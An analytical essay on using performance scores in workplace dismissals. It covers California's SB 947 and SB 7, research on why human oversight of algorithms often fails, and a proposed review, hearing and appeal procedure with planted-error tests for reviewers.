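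The Allegheny and hiring results are compatible. The call staff had accurate information that the faulty scores left out, just as a manager might know that a scanner broke. The hiring managers were overruling a test that worked, often because of an impression, such as merely liking an applicant.

### Accuracy and the right to be heard

Even if a score were right more often than any manager, a worker who lost her job because of it could still ask for the reasons and a chance to answer them. Her answer might correct an error, since she may know that a reprimand in her file belongs to someone else. But she would have a claim to a hearing even if hearings never changed an outcome, because dismissing someone for poor work is an accusation, and an accused person has a claim to know what she supposedly did and to respond. She can dispute "you missed these four deadlines", but not "people with your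 profile usually underperform". Having to give reasons also makes it harder for an employer to dismiss her on a manager's whim or an unexamined formula.

The Houston court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too flawed to use, but let them pursue their separate due process claim.

Defenders of the score can reasonably reply that a worse decision-maker is also unfair. When a manager hires a low-scoring applicant over a high-scoring one because they support the same football club, the high-scoring applicant loses a job without a hearing and never learns why. Hearings can also favour people who argue well or get on with their boss. If an employer has to cut a fixed number of posts, sparing one employee after a hearing means dismissing another, who may have a better case for staying.

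This reply is strongest against managers who can overrule a score without explaining themselves, and weaker against a hearing where the worker answers specific reasons and the person deciding has to justify the result. But even a good hearing can lower accuracy. Suppose a score leads to 40 dismissals, 10 of them wrongful, and hearings reverse 4 of the wrongful ones and 6 of the 30 justified ones. Then 6 people still lose their jobs wrongly and 6 stay who should have gone, so mistakes rise from 10 to 12. If a wrongful dismissal is twice as bad as wrongly keeping someone, though, the total harm falls from 20 to 18. An employer can't determine from accuracy figures whether "twice as bad" is the right weight. Telling all 40 people the reasons and hearing their answers also doesn't reduce accuracy in itself, since mistakes increase only if the person deciding then reverses more justified dismissals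 than wrongful ones.

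## California's law on automated discipline and dismissal

From 1 July 2027, California will require employers to check some scores before disciplining or dismissing anyone based on them, but employers will not have to hear from the employee first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 947 (SB 947) or the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 7. Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced both bills, said in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that SB 947 would be the first such law in the nation.

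GovBuddy, a site that tracks California legislation, reproduces the statute on its page *SB 947* (2026). Under the law, an automated decision system is a computational process that issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion, and that materially affects people. Databases and calculators do not count, so a log of scan times would fall outside the law, but it would probably cover a performance score computed from that log. Public employers must also comply, including school districts that use scores like Houston's. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

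The law's main duties apply only to discipline and termination. A manager who used the payroll clerk's flight-risk score to refuse her a course or a promotion would not have to corroborate the score. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the bill as it stood in June 2026 would also have banned employers from predicting a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions for use in an employment decision, including one about training or promotion. This ban would have ruled out most uses of a flight-risk score, but it is not in the final text.

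Employers may not use a system to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion. They also may not "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. Some software estimates which groups of employees are likely to unionise. Because SB 947 has "and" where SB 7 had "or", an employer might argue that it can legally make such predictions as long as it punishes nobody.

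### What the employer has to do

An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as appraisals, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews.

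The employer has to leave the output out of the decision if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it wrong, misleading or incomplete. The employer could still dismiss the employee on other grounds, such as a theft that a colleague saw.

An employer that relied primarily on a system for a decision must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose this reliance, confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name someone to contact and mention the ban on retaliation. If the employee asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used. The statute sets no deadline for providing this description, and it doesn't entitle the employee to see the score or the evidence that the reviewer relied on. The June version would have required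 employers to provide both.

### One dismissal in three versions

Suppose the picker whose scanner broke works at a warehouse in California. Software combines her speed and idle time into a score of 31 out of 100 and recommends dismissing her because the score is below the cut-off of 35. Without the 25 minutes she spent waiting for a new scanner, she would have scored 40.

If every score below 35 produces a dismissal letter and the personnel department sends it without further review, the employer has relied solely on the system. That is illegal even when the score is right. Having a manager sign the letter without reading it would not help much. The employer could argue that, because a person took part, it relied on the system primarily rather than solely, but it would then have to show that somebody corroborated the decision.

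A manager might instead open the scan log, find the same gaps and confirm the dismissal. The employer has still relied primarily on the score, so it must give the picker a notice and, if she asks, a description of her data. But the statute lets the manager corroborate the decision with the system's own data, so on a literal reading this dismissal is legal.

The manager might instead weigh the score alongside an appraisal, the worker's attendance and comments from colleagues. If the employer did not rely primarily on the score, the duties to corroborate, notify and describe the data do not apply.

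| Basis for the dismissal | What the law requires | Does the broken scanner come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | The employer may not do this | No |
| The score and a manager who rereads the scan log | Corroboration, for which the log may be enough; a notice; a description of her data on request | Probably not |
| The score as one item among several | The same if the employer primarily relied on the score; otherwise none of these steps | Only if another item mentions it |

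### How much reliance is "primary"

The statute does not define "primarily relies". National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), an analysis for employers, predicts litigation over the phrase.

Suppose the manager gives 40 per cent of the weight to the picker's score, 25 to the appraisal, 20 to attendance and 15 to her colleagues' comments. The employer relied primarily on the score if "primarily" means more than on any other item, but not if it means more than on all the others combined. A court could also ask whether the picker would have kept her job with a better score, which is close to the changed-score test. The EU's Court of Justice left a similar doubt in *SCHUFA*, where it asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score.

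Few managers assign such weights, and the items may not be independent. If the supervisor saw the score before writing the appraisal, as some Houston teachers said their principals did, the appraisal may repeat the score, and the two together carry 65 per cent of the weight. The statute lists supervisors' evaluations among the information that can corroborate an output, but does not require supervisors to write them before seeing the output.

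Because the law's required steps apply only when an employer primarily relies on an automated system, an employer has a reason to add documents to the file and call the system's score one factor among many. The burden of proof partly counters this incentive. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the required steps.

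However, this rule is carelessly worded. It applies once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Read literally, that phrase does not cover ordinary dismissals. The word "deactivation" appears nowhere else in the statute and seems to be left over from earlier drafts. Later in the same sentence, the rule refers to a "disciplinary or termination decision", so a court may well treat the mismatch as a drafting error, but an employer could argue otherwise.

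An employer that considers the score secondary sends no notice, so the employee may never learn that there was a score to challenge.

### What rereading the data can reveal

TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says that a human must support an automated decision with their own evidence. The statute requires less, because the human can use the system's data "or" other information. Rereading the system's data may or may not help the human catch a mistake, depending on where the mistake is.

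A careful reviewer can find the error when software misreads accurate data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. Someone who watched the recording could have seen that the other driver was to blame.

When the record is wrong or incomplete, rereading it will usually confirm the score. The picker's log shows the same 25-minute gap however carefully the manager studies it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports chronic absenteeism from timecards when the employee is on legally protected leave. The timecards confirm the absences, and the reviewer discovers the leave only by opening the employee's file, which the law permits but does not require.

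The statute refers to data "collected or used" to produce the output, so it seems to allow a reviewer to check either the original records or the values the tool received. These can differ. In Allegheny County, a fault fed the child-welfare tool wrong values while the correct ones remained in the original records. A reviewer who checked those records could have found the fault, but one who checked only what the tool had received would have seen the wrong values.

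Suppose that 100 employees fall below a cut-off for dismissal, 12 of them wrongly: 4 because the software misread good data, and 8 because the data are wrong or incomplete. A reviewer who rereads the data without error will clear the 4. The other 8 will lose their jobs and receive notice that a human corroborated the output, because the reviewer relies on the same faulty data.

A court could require more, since "corroborate" often means to support a claim with separate evidence. But the statute expressly lists the system's data as an option. Legislators also removed the June version's requirement for an "independent investigation", so a court would find it hard to read that requirement back in.

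The ban on using "incomplete" output may protect the picker better. If she tells the reviewer about the scanner and the reviewer concludes that the score leaves out something important, the employer is barred from using the score. But the reviewer doesn't have to ask her, and she receives the notice only when the employer announces its decision.

### What SB 7 would have done

SB 7 began as a much stronger bill. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 7* (2025) describes the July 2025 version, which prohibited employers from relying solely or primarily on a system for discipline or dismissal and required them to investigate for themselves. Workers could correct errors in their data and appeal to a reviewer who had not taken part in the original decision and could overturn it. According to LegiPlex, another site that tracks bills, an early version gave workers 30 days to appeal and employers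 14 business days to respond, and employers had to correct a wrong decision within 21 business days.

The Assembly then removed the appeal, the right to correct errors and the worker's right to sue, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7*. The bill therefore no longer included an appeal when the governor vetoed it. The final text, in the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), still required employers to tell workers about a right to "access and correct" their data, although the bill no longer gave them the right to correct it.

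| | SB 7, July 2025 | SB 7 as passed | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden reliance | Primary | Sole | Sole |
| Reviewer's task | Investigate and gather supporting information | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate with the system's data or other information |
| Ban on using output that fails review | Not specified | No | Yes |
| Appeal | Yes | No | No |
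| Access to own data | Yes, with a right to correct it | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Worker can sue for damages | Yes | No | No |

SB 7 as passed required a wider search than SB 947 does, because the reviewer had to look beyond the output for any other relevant information. But it did not specify what should happen after the review. *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips, pointed out that the reviewer did not have to overturn the result. SB 947 does attach a consequence to its narrower check. Ideally, a law would require the wider search and attach a consequence to it, so that the reviewer of the picker's score would have to look for the equipment fault and the employer could not use the score once the reviewer had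 found the fault.

Newsom gave three reasons for vetoing SB 7 in October 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even harmless tools, and to a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because ratings can help employers reward good staff. He also wanted to see how well forthcoming privacy rules worked before adding a new law. SB 947 drops the requirement for notice before use and the ban on customer ratings. It also leaves out hiring, promotion and the allocation of work, which SB 7 covered in part. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the new bill also drops the protections for gig workers.

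### The unions' case and the employers' case

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills. In a joint letter for SB 947, the federation and its allies argued that software lets employers manage people with new speed, scale and secrecy, and that human oversight would prevent abuse and mistakes. They also cited the Resume Builder poll as finding that 20 per cent of managers who use AI for critical decisions let it make them without human input. Most of those managers did so often rather than all the time.

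The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly, includes a more persuasive example from the bills' author. An employer's system dismissed a software developer in California because of an error in its data, then locked him out of the office and his workstation without any human involvement. The employer eventually resolved the matter, but the developer lost three weeks' pay. SB 947 would forbid a dismissal like that, but it might not save his job if a manager merely reread the faulty record.

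A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that SB 947 covered low-risk uses, would be expensive to follow and would expose small firms to lawsuits over any mistake. It added that the bill would discourage companies from developing tools that could reduce bias. The objection about low-risk uses was stronger against SB 7, which called for notices about scheduling and task allocation, than against a law about discipline and dismissal.

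The argument about bias deserves more weight, since managers who overruled a hiring test made worse hires. But a reviewer under SB 947 can only stop the employer from using an output against an employee, and cannot use the law to dismiss someone the score would have kept. If reviewers made mistakes, then, some people who should have been dismissed would mainly keep their jobs, and an employer with other evidence against them could still act on it.

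Employers also had a fair complaint that SB 7 gave workers a right to correct data but did not set out how to resolve disagreements, so a worker could "correct" every record of a late arrival. Legislators could have met this objection by adding a procedure for settling disputes, but they removed the right instead.

### Privacy rules and related laws

As his third reason for the veto, Newsom wrote that rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency would help employees and independent contractors understand how automated decision-making technology uses their personal data. The agency enforces the state's consumer privacy act, and state law requires it to regulate people's rights to obtain information about automated decision-making and to opt out of it.

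An employer that follows SB 947's notice requirements generally doesn't have to meet similar ones in other state laws. However, businesses subject to the privacy act must still follow the agency's rules. An employer may therefore corroborate the picker's score properly and still have obligations to her under the privacy rules. Those rules could matter most for gig workers, whose personal data they can protect even though the workers have no rights under SB 947.

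Two companion laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). AB 1883, much like the European ban, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer someone's emotional state, with an exception for safety. Employers must already give notice before mass layoffs, and SB 951 requires more detail in those notices if AI or other automation is replacing the jobs. It covers why the jobs are being cut, not how the employer chose whom to dismiss.

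### Who can enforce the law

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, but an employee cannot sue for her own losses. She may be able to sue under the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees recover civil penalties on California's behalf. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) criticises this arrangement because she cannot claim lost wages or compensation for distress.

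The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show how legislators weakened enforcement. An early version let workers sue for damages. Later versions dropped that right, and a further amendment allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law rather than requiring it.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but the statute does not specify how to count violations. An employer that dismissed 200 people on their scores alone would face $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, or $200,000 if the missing notices counted separately. The Commissioner or a prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and a court order. Small penalties can add up, as Amazon's fine under the warehouse quota law shows.

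If the picker earns $900 a week and is out of work for ten weeks, she loses $9,000 in wages, which the penalty does not replace.

Enforcement will also depend on the Commissioner's budget. For SB 7, the Commissioner's office expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that, and said it would need more if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints a year. SB 947 should produce fewer complaints because it covers fewer decisions, but a few dozen still seems low for a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary workers.

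A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers sue for their actual losses or up to $20,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 if the employer broke the law wilfully or repeatedly. According to the National Law Review commentary, the bill is unlikely to advance. Legislators in New York and New Jersey are considering bills similar to California's.

Under SB 947, the picker can call the contact named in her notice, ask for a description of her data and complain to the Labor Commissioner. If the description includes 37 idle minutes, she can explain that she spent 25 of them waiting for a scanner. But the employer does not have to reopen the case, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a right to a review.

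## A review and appeal procedure that can change the outcome

Governments that use algorithms in important decisions often require a person to oversee them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world and argues that this safeguard mostly fails. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

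His main objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, raising detention rates. Training and instructions to check the machine do not eliminate automation bias, and explanations of a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Checking a prediction can also be harder than making one. This is a problem when an employer buys a tool because it predicts better than managers do, then relies on those managers to find the tool's mistakes.

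Green also argues that oversight policies lend legitimacy to tools that nobody should be using. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. The system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An employer could similarly buy a poor scoring tool, have a manager sign the dismissals and blame the manager if one proves wrongful. Better reviewers would not fully answer this objection, because if a tool is unacceptable for spying on staff, catching all its errors only makes it easier to defend.

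### Justify the tool and test the oversight first

Green opposes both letting algorithms decide alone and banning them all. He proposes that a public agency publish a written case for a tool and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology, with the city council deciding.

The agency would have to justify using the tool in the decision at all. Green would forbid some uses outright. Whether other uses are justified depends on how much the decision needs individual judgement, and on whether rigorous tests have shown the tool to be accurate, fair and open to inspection.

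| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool not shown to be trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| Tool shown to be trustworthy | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Dismissal for poor performance belongs in the right-hand column because no rule can list every good excuse in advance. Houston's secret and unstable scores would therefore have had no role in dismissals. Even a sound score could only support a manager's decision, and only if research showed that it helped.

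The agency would also have to show that people can oversee the tool in practice. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will do the job, followed by continued monitoring once the tool is in use. Until such evidence exists, he would assume that the oversight does not work.

His proposal is for governments, though he says much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A private employer has no city council to ask, so staff representatives might be the nearest equivalent. The experiments are a bigger problem, because they need right answers to compare decisions with. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that some aims of oversight, such as fairness, have no clear standard to test against. Nobody can say for certain which employees deserve dismissal, but an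 employer can at least test whether reviewers notice records it knows are false.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers accept that oversight often fails but think it can work under the right conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say the reviewer needs four things: causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to pay attention and act on a decision) and fitting intentions (a wish to prevent the harm).

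The picker in the California example had a broken scanner, which pushed her score below the cut-off for dismissal. Her reviewer has causal power if they can stop the dismissal, and epistemic access if they can find out about the scanner. A reviewer with 60 cases to finish by Friday may lack self-control in this sense, however conscientious they are. A reviewer with a target for removing low scorers, as Houston's principals had, may lack fitting intentions.

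This definition of effective oversight does not show that people can usually meet its conditions. Sterz and colleagues call the research results mixed. They cite the Allegheny study, in which child-welfare staff resisted many faulty scores, as a success, and warn against giving up on oversight before working out what it requires. Green thinks some improvement is likely and lists methods worth testing. The two sides differ mainly over what an employer may assume before it has any evidence. Green has the better case on this point, because the employee is harmed if the assumption is wrong.

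Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, partly agree with him. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a procedure that looks thorough but prevents no harm would fail. The steps below are meant to meet the four conditions for the picker, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### A view recorded before the score

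The reviewer should first read the picker's file without the score, then record a provisional view and the reasons for it in a form that nobody can edit later. The file should also leave out anything that merely repeats the score, such as an appraisal written by someone who had already seen the score.

This step is meant to prevent anchoring. Sterz and colleagues explain that someone who has seen a low score tends to notice the facts that fit it, so they suggest revealing the output only after the reviewer has decided. They also cite research in which making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly countered the effect, though people then liked the system less. Green is sceptical of most remedies but considers this one promising, and cites two experimental studies in which such prompts improved joint decisions. Neither he nor Sterz's team cites a test of it on dismissals.

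If only people with low scores are sent for review, the reviewer knows the score is low before opening the file. An employer could avoid this by mixing in old files of workers with ordinary scores and removing the names from every file. For every ten real cases, the reviewer might read twenty others. This takes longer, but it also shows how often the reviewer would dismiss someone the software had never flagged.

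*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction that helps explain why the order matters. A person and a system can judge a case independently, or the person's judgement can come to depend partly on how the system presents the case. Then the person has less independent judgement to check the system against.

### Inputs, error rate and a hearing

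Next, the reviewer sees the score, the data behind it and the tool's known error rate. The data should be specific enough to check, such as "no scans from 10.05 to 10.30", which the reviewer can compare with an equipment log. A statement that idle time contributed heavily to the score explains the calculation but can't be checked this way.

The evidence for showing reviewers more information is weak. Green cites studies in which transparency about a model made people worse at finding its errors, and Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from showing how confident a system is. The Allegheny study is more encouraging about giving reviewers the original records. Staff there had those records and resisted faulty scores, but the study did not show that having the records was the reason.

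The useful error rate is the share of people below the cut-off whom earlier reviews and appeals found to be there by mistake. It will be too low if some mistakes were never discovered. Suppose it is 12 in 100. Based on the files alone, the reviewer wants to keep 9 of the 12 people who are there by mistake, but also 22 of the 88 whose low scores are deserved.

| Reviewer's first view | Employees | Below the cut-off by mistake | Chance that the score is wrong |
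|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 31 | 9 | 29% |
| Dismiss | 69 | 3 | 4% |

A disagreement more than doubles the chance that the score is wrong, which is a good reason to investigate. But the reviewer would be wrong in 22 of the 31 cases if they overruled the score without investigating. In the second row, three people are below the cut-off by mistake even though their files also look bad, so the employer should hear everyone, not only those the reviewer is inclined to keep.

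At the hearing, the picker can say that her scanner broke. She should receive the data a few days earlier, so that she can work out what caused each gap, and she should be able to bring a colleague. The reviewer then checks her account against the equipment log or with the person she reported the fault to. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has quoted guidance that calls for a similar review of all the relevant data, including anything the person adds.

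The Amazon and Uber cases do not show how many wrongful dismissals a hearing prevents, but the picker should be able to answer an accusation whatever that number is. A hearing also favours people who argue well. The employer can reduce this bias, but not remove it, by asking everyone the same questions and accepting written answers.

### Time, authority and reasons for agreeing

Ten cases a month could take a reviewer 25 hours. This allows 20 minutes for a first look at each of 30 files, made up of the ten real cases and 20 old ones, and another 90 minutes for each real case to check the data, hold the hearing and write the decision. If the employer adds these hours to a full-time job, the reviewer will probably skim the files to save time. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine oversight, and Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward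 quick acceptance of a system's output.

Protected time may not keep people attentive if the work is dull. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and colleagues, and not knowing whether their comments made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to examine made the work more interesting, and they valued a way to share cases with each other. They still doubted whether their work mattered, and the researchers concluded that a better interface could not fix this.

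The study is very small and the stakes were low, so it provides little direct evidence about dismissals. Still, its explanation for the doubts would apply to an employer whose reviewers never learn what happened after they questioned a score. Telling them takes little effort and might also motivate them, since *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could make people more likely to want to do oversight well.

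Authority means that the reviewer can cancel the dismissal without the approval of the manager who wants it. If cancelling needs a director's approval and confirming doesn't, confirming is the easier choice in every hard case. The reviewer's own performance appraisal should not depend on how many dismissals they confirm.

Paperwork can create the same imbalance. Employers sometimes require reasons only when a reviewer departs from the score. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand even when they doubt it, because they fear they could not justify overriding it. They report no experiment on this, but a simple remedy is to have reviewers complete the same form whether they follow the score or depart from it.

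A reviewer who agrees with the score has to give a reason beyond the score itself, so "her score was 31" is not enough. An adequate reason would be "she was below the expected rate on 14 of 20 shifts, and the equipment log shows no faults on those days", which requires the reviewer to open the log. Without this requirement, a reviewer can accept a score without checking it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score.

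Recording reasons for agreeing with the score also protects the employer. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), organisations need to identify reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may legally count as solely automated. A reviewer can write plausible reasons after deciding to follow the score, so the employer should compare those reasons with the view the reviewer recorded before seeing it. If the reviewer first wanted to keep 31 people, then switched to dismissal for 28 of them after seeing the scores but no new facts, the scores determined the outcome in those 28 cases.

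### An appeal to someone uninvolved

Suppose the reviewer confirms the picker's dismissal because the equipment log has no entry for that day. The picker should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision and does not report to anyone who did. In a small firm, this person may have to be an outsider.

The appeal can fail for the same reason as the first review. Someone who starts by reading a colleague's confident decision may anchor on it, so the person hearing the appeal should look at the evidence and the picker's objections first. Each reviewer's responsibilities also need to be clear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. A first reviewer who knows the decision can be appealed might check less, and the person hearing the appeal might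 assume the first reviewer had checked the data.

Where possible, the dismissal should wait until the appeal ends. At the picker's wage of $900 a week, a two-week appeal costs the employer $1,800, though the employer also gets two weeks' work. Delaying dismissal gives every worker facing it a reason to appeal, including those with no case, so the decision needs a short deadline. If the employer has good reason to keep someone off the site, such as a threat of violence, it can suspend them on full pay.

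The person hearing the appeal also needs the power to correct the data. If a colleague confirms that the scanner broke, and the employer reinstates the picker but leaves the 25 idle minutes in her record, she could get another low score next month. The employer should recalculate her score and correct any warning or appraisal that relied on the old one.

Her appeal may also reveal a fault that affects other people. If the log omitted every scanner that broke that week, each worker who waited for a replacement has a false gap. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system, and here findings from the first need to reach the people responsible for the second. The employer should search for similar gaps and reopen those cases without waiting for the workers to complain. Where discipline depends on a ranking, correcting one score can push someone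 else into the slowest 5 per cent. It would be unfair to discipline that person retrospectively because a colleague's appeal succeeded.

This procedure makes decisions slower and less uniform. One reviewer may accept an undocumented fault that another rejects. The employer can measure this inconsistency by occasionally giving two reviewers the same file. It should also compare outcomes between groups of employees, because discretion can introduce bias that the score did not have. Green cites studies in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. If reviewers spare 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women with similar scores and records, the disparity comes from the review rather than the software.

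### Planted errors and other checks on reviewers

An employer can easily check that its reviewers have attended a course and that the software has a button for rejecting a score. Langer and colleagues warn that such a checklist may show compliance without showing that the oversight works. An employer can instead test whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, but this costs more and needs people who know how to run such studies. It is also unsettled how often to repeat the test, for instance after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using tests where a checklist leaves doubt.

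Review times are an easy first check. A reviewer who confirmed a dismissal in 40 seconds cannot have compared a month of scans with an equipment log. A long review time is weaker evidence of a careful review, since the reviewer may have left the file open during a break, and the recruiters who spent longer on each résumé in Dell'Acqua's experiment were not clearly more accurate. Override rates have the weaknesses described earlier. Reversal rates on appeal are more informative because someone has looked at the case again, but a rate near zero could mean that the first reviews are excellent or that the appeals just repeat them.

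An organisation can test more directly whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors. For example, the personnel department changes a competent worker's score from 62 to 31, or deletes the record of a broken scanner, and sends the case for review with the others. Someone outside the process keeps a list of the planted cases and withdraws each one as soon as the reviewer records a decision, before anybody contacts the employee. ICO's *Human review* lists a similar option, a "mystery shopping" exercise with deliberately misleading information. It also recommends logging reviewers' reasoning and being able to re-examine the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer.

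Suppose a good reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors. If the planted errors are equally hard and independent of each other, the chance of catching exactly k out of n is

P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the results for 0 to 5 out of 10 gives about 3 per cent. An employer that sees a reviewer catch five or fewer therefore has good reason to doubt that they catch 80 per cent. But ten errors are too few to clear anyone, as the table shows.

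| Errors planted | Result that prompts an inquiry | Chance that someone who catches 80% gets this result | Chance that someone who catches only 50% avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer caught | 3% | 38% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer caught | 3% | 13% |

With 30 good reviewers, the employer should also expect about one of them to fail the ten-error test by bad luck. A poor result should lead to a closer look at that person's cases, not straight to discipline. (It would be odd to punish reviewers on an unexamined score.)

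A reviewer who overturns every low score will catch every planted error. The employer therefore also has to check whether the reviewer can tell genuine low scores from planted ones.

The result also depends on which errors the employer plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Human reviewers of personnel files may behave differently, but a missing fault report is the same kind of error. An employer that plants only implausible numbers could therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the same doubt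 would apply to a workplace test.

A planted case cannot go to a hearing, because that would mean telling a competent worker that she might lose her job. The test therefore covers only the reviewer's desk work. Even then, a mistake in the withdrawal list could lead to a real dismissal, so copies of old files with invented names are safer than live files. Reviewers should know that the employer plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Secret tests could destroy the trust of reviewers, whose honest disagreement the employer needs, though they might be more realistic.

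### When few people appeal

An employer may receive few appeals because appealing is difficult or risky for staff, rather than because they find its decisions fair. Green criticises a right to human review after an automated decision because it puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use the right. The picker may not know that software scored her, or may need to spend her time finding another job. An employee who received a final warning might keep quiet because the manager who issued it also decides her shifts.

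In Houston, twelve teachers left or changed posts before their hearings took place, so a count of hearings would have made it look as if none of them had objected.

The number of appeals also limits how much even an excellent appeal procedure can help. Suppose the first reviewer wrongly confirms 30 dismissals, and the person hearing appeals catches 70 per cent of such mistakes. If all 30 employees appeal, 21 keep their jobs, but only 7 do if 10 appeal.

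To check whether decisions that nobody appealed were right, the employer can have an uninvolved person re-examine a random sample of them. If a company dismisses 200 people and 4 appeal, it might check 50 of the other 196 cases. If 5 of those 50 dismissals were wrongful, the estimate for all 196 would be about 20, although with so small a sample the true number could be as low as 7 or as high as 40. The company should offer the 5 their jobs back and look for the same errors in the remaining 146 files. It could also make the appeal automatic for every dismissal based on a score, so that employees have to opt out rather than ask for one.
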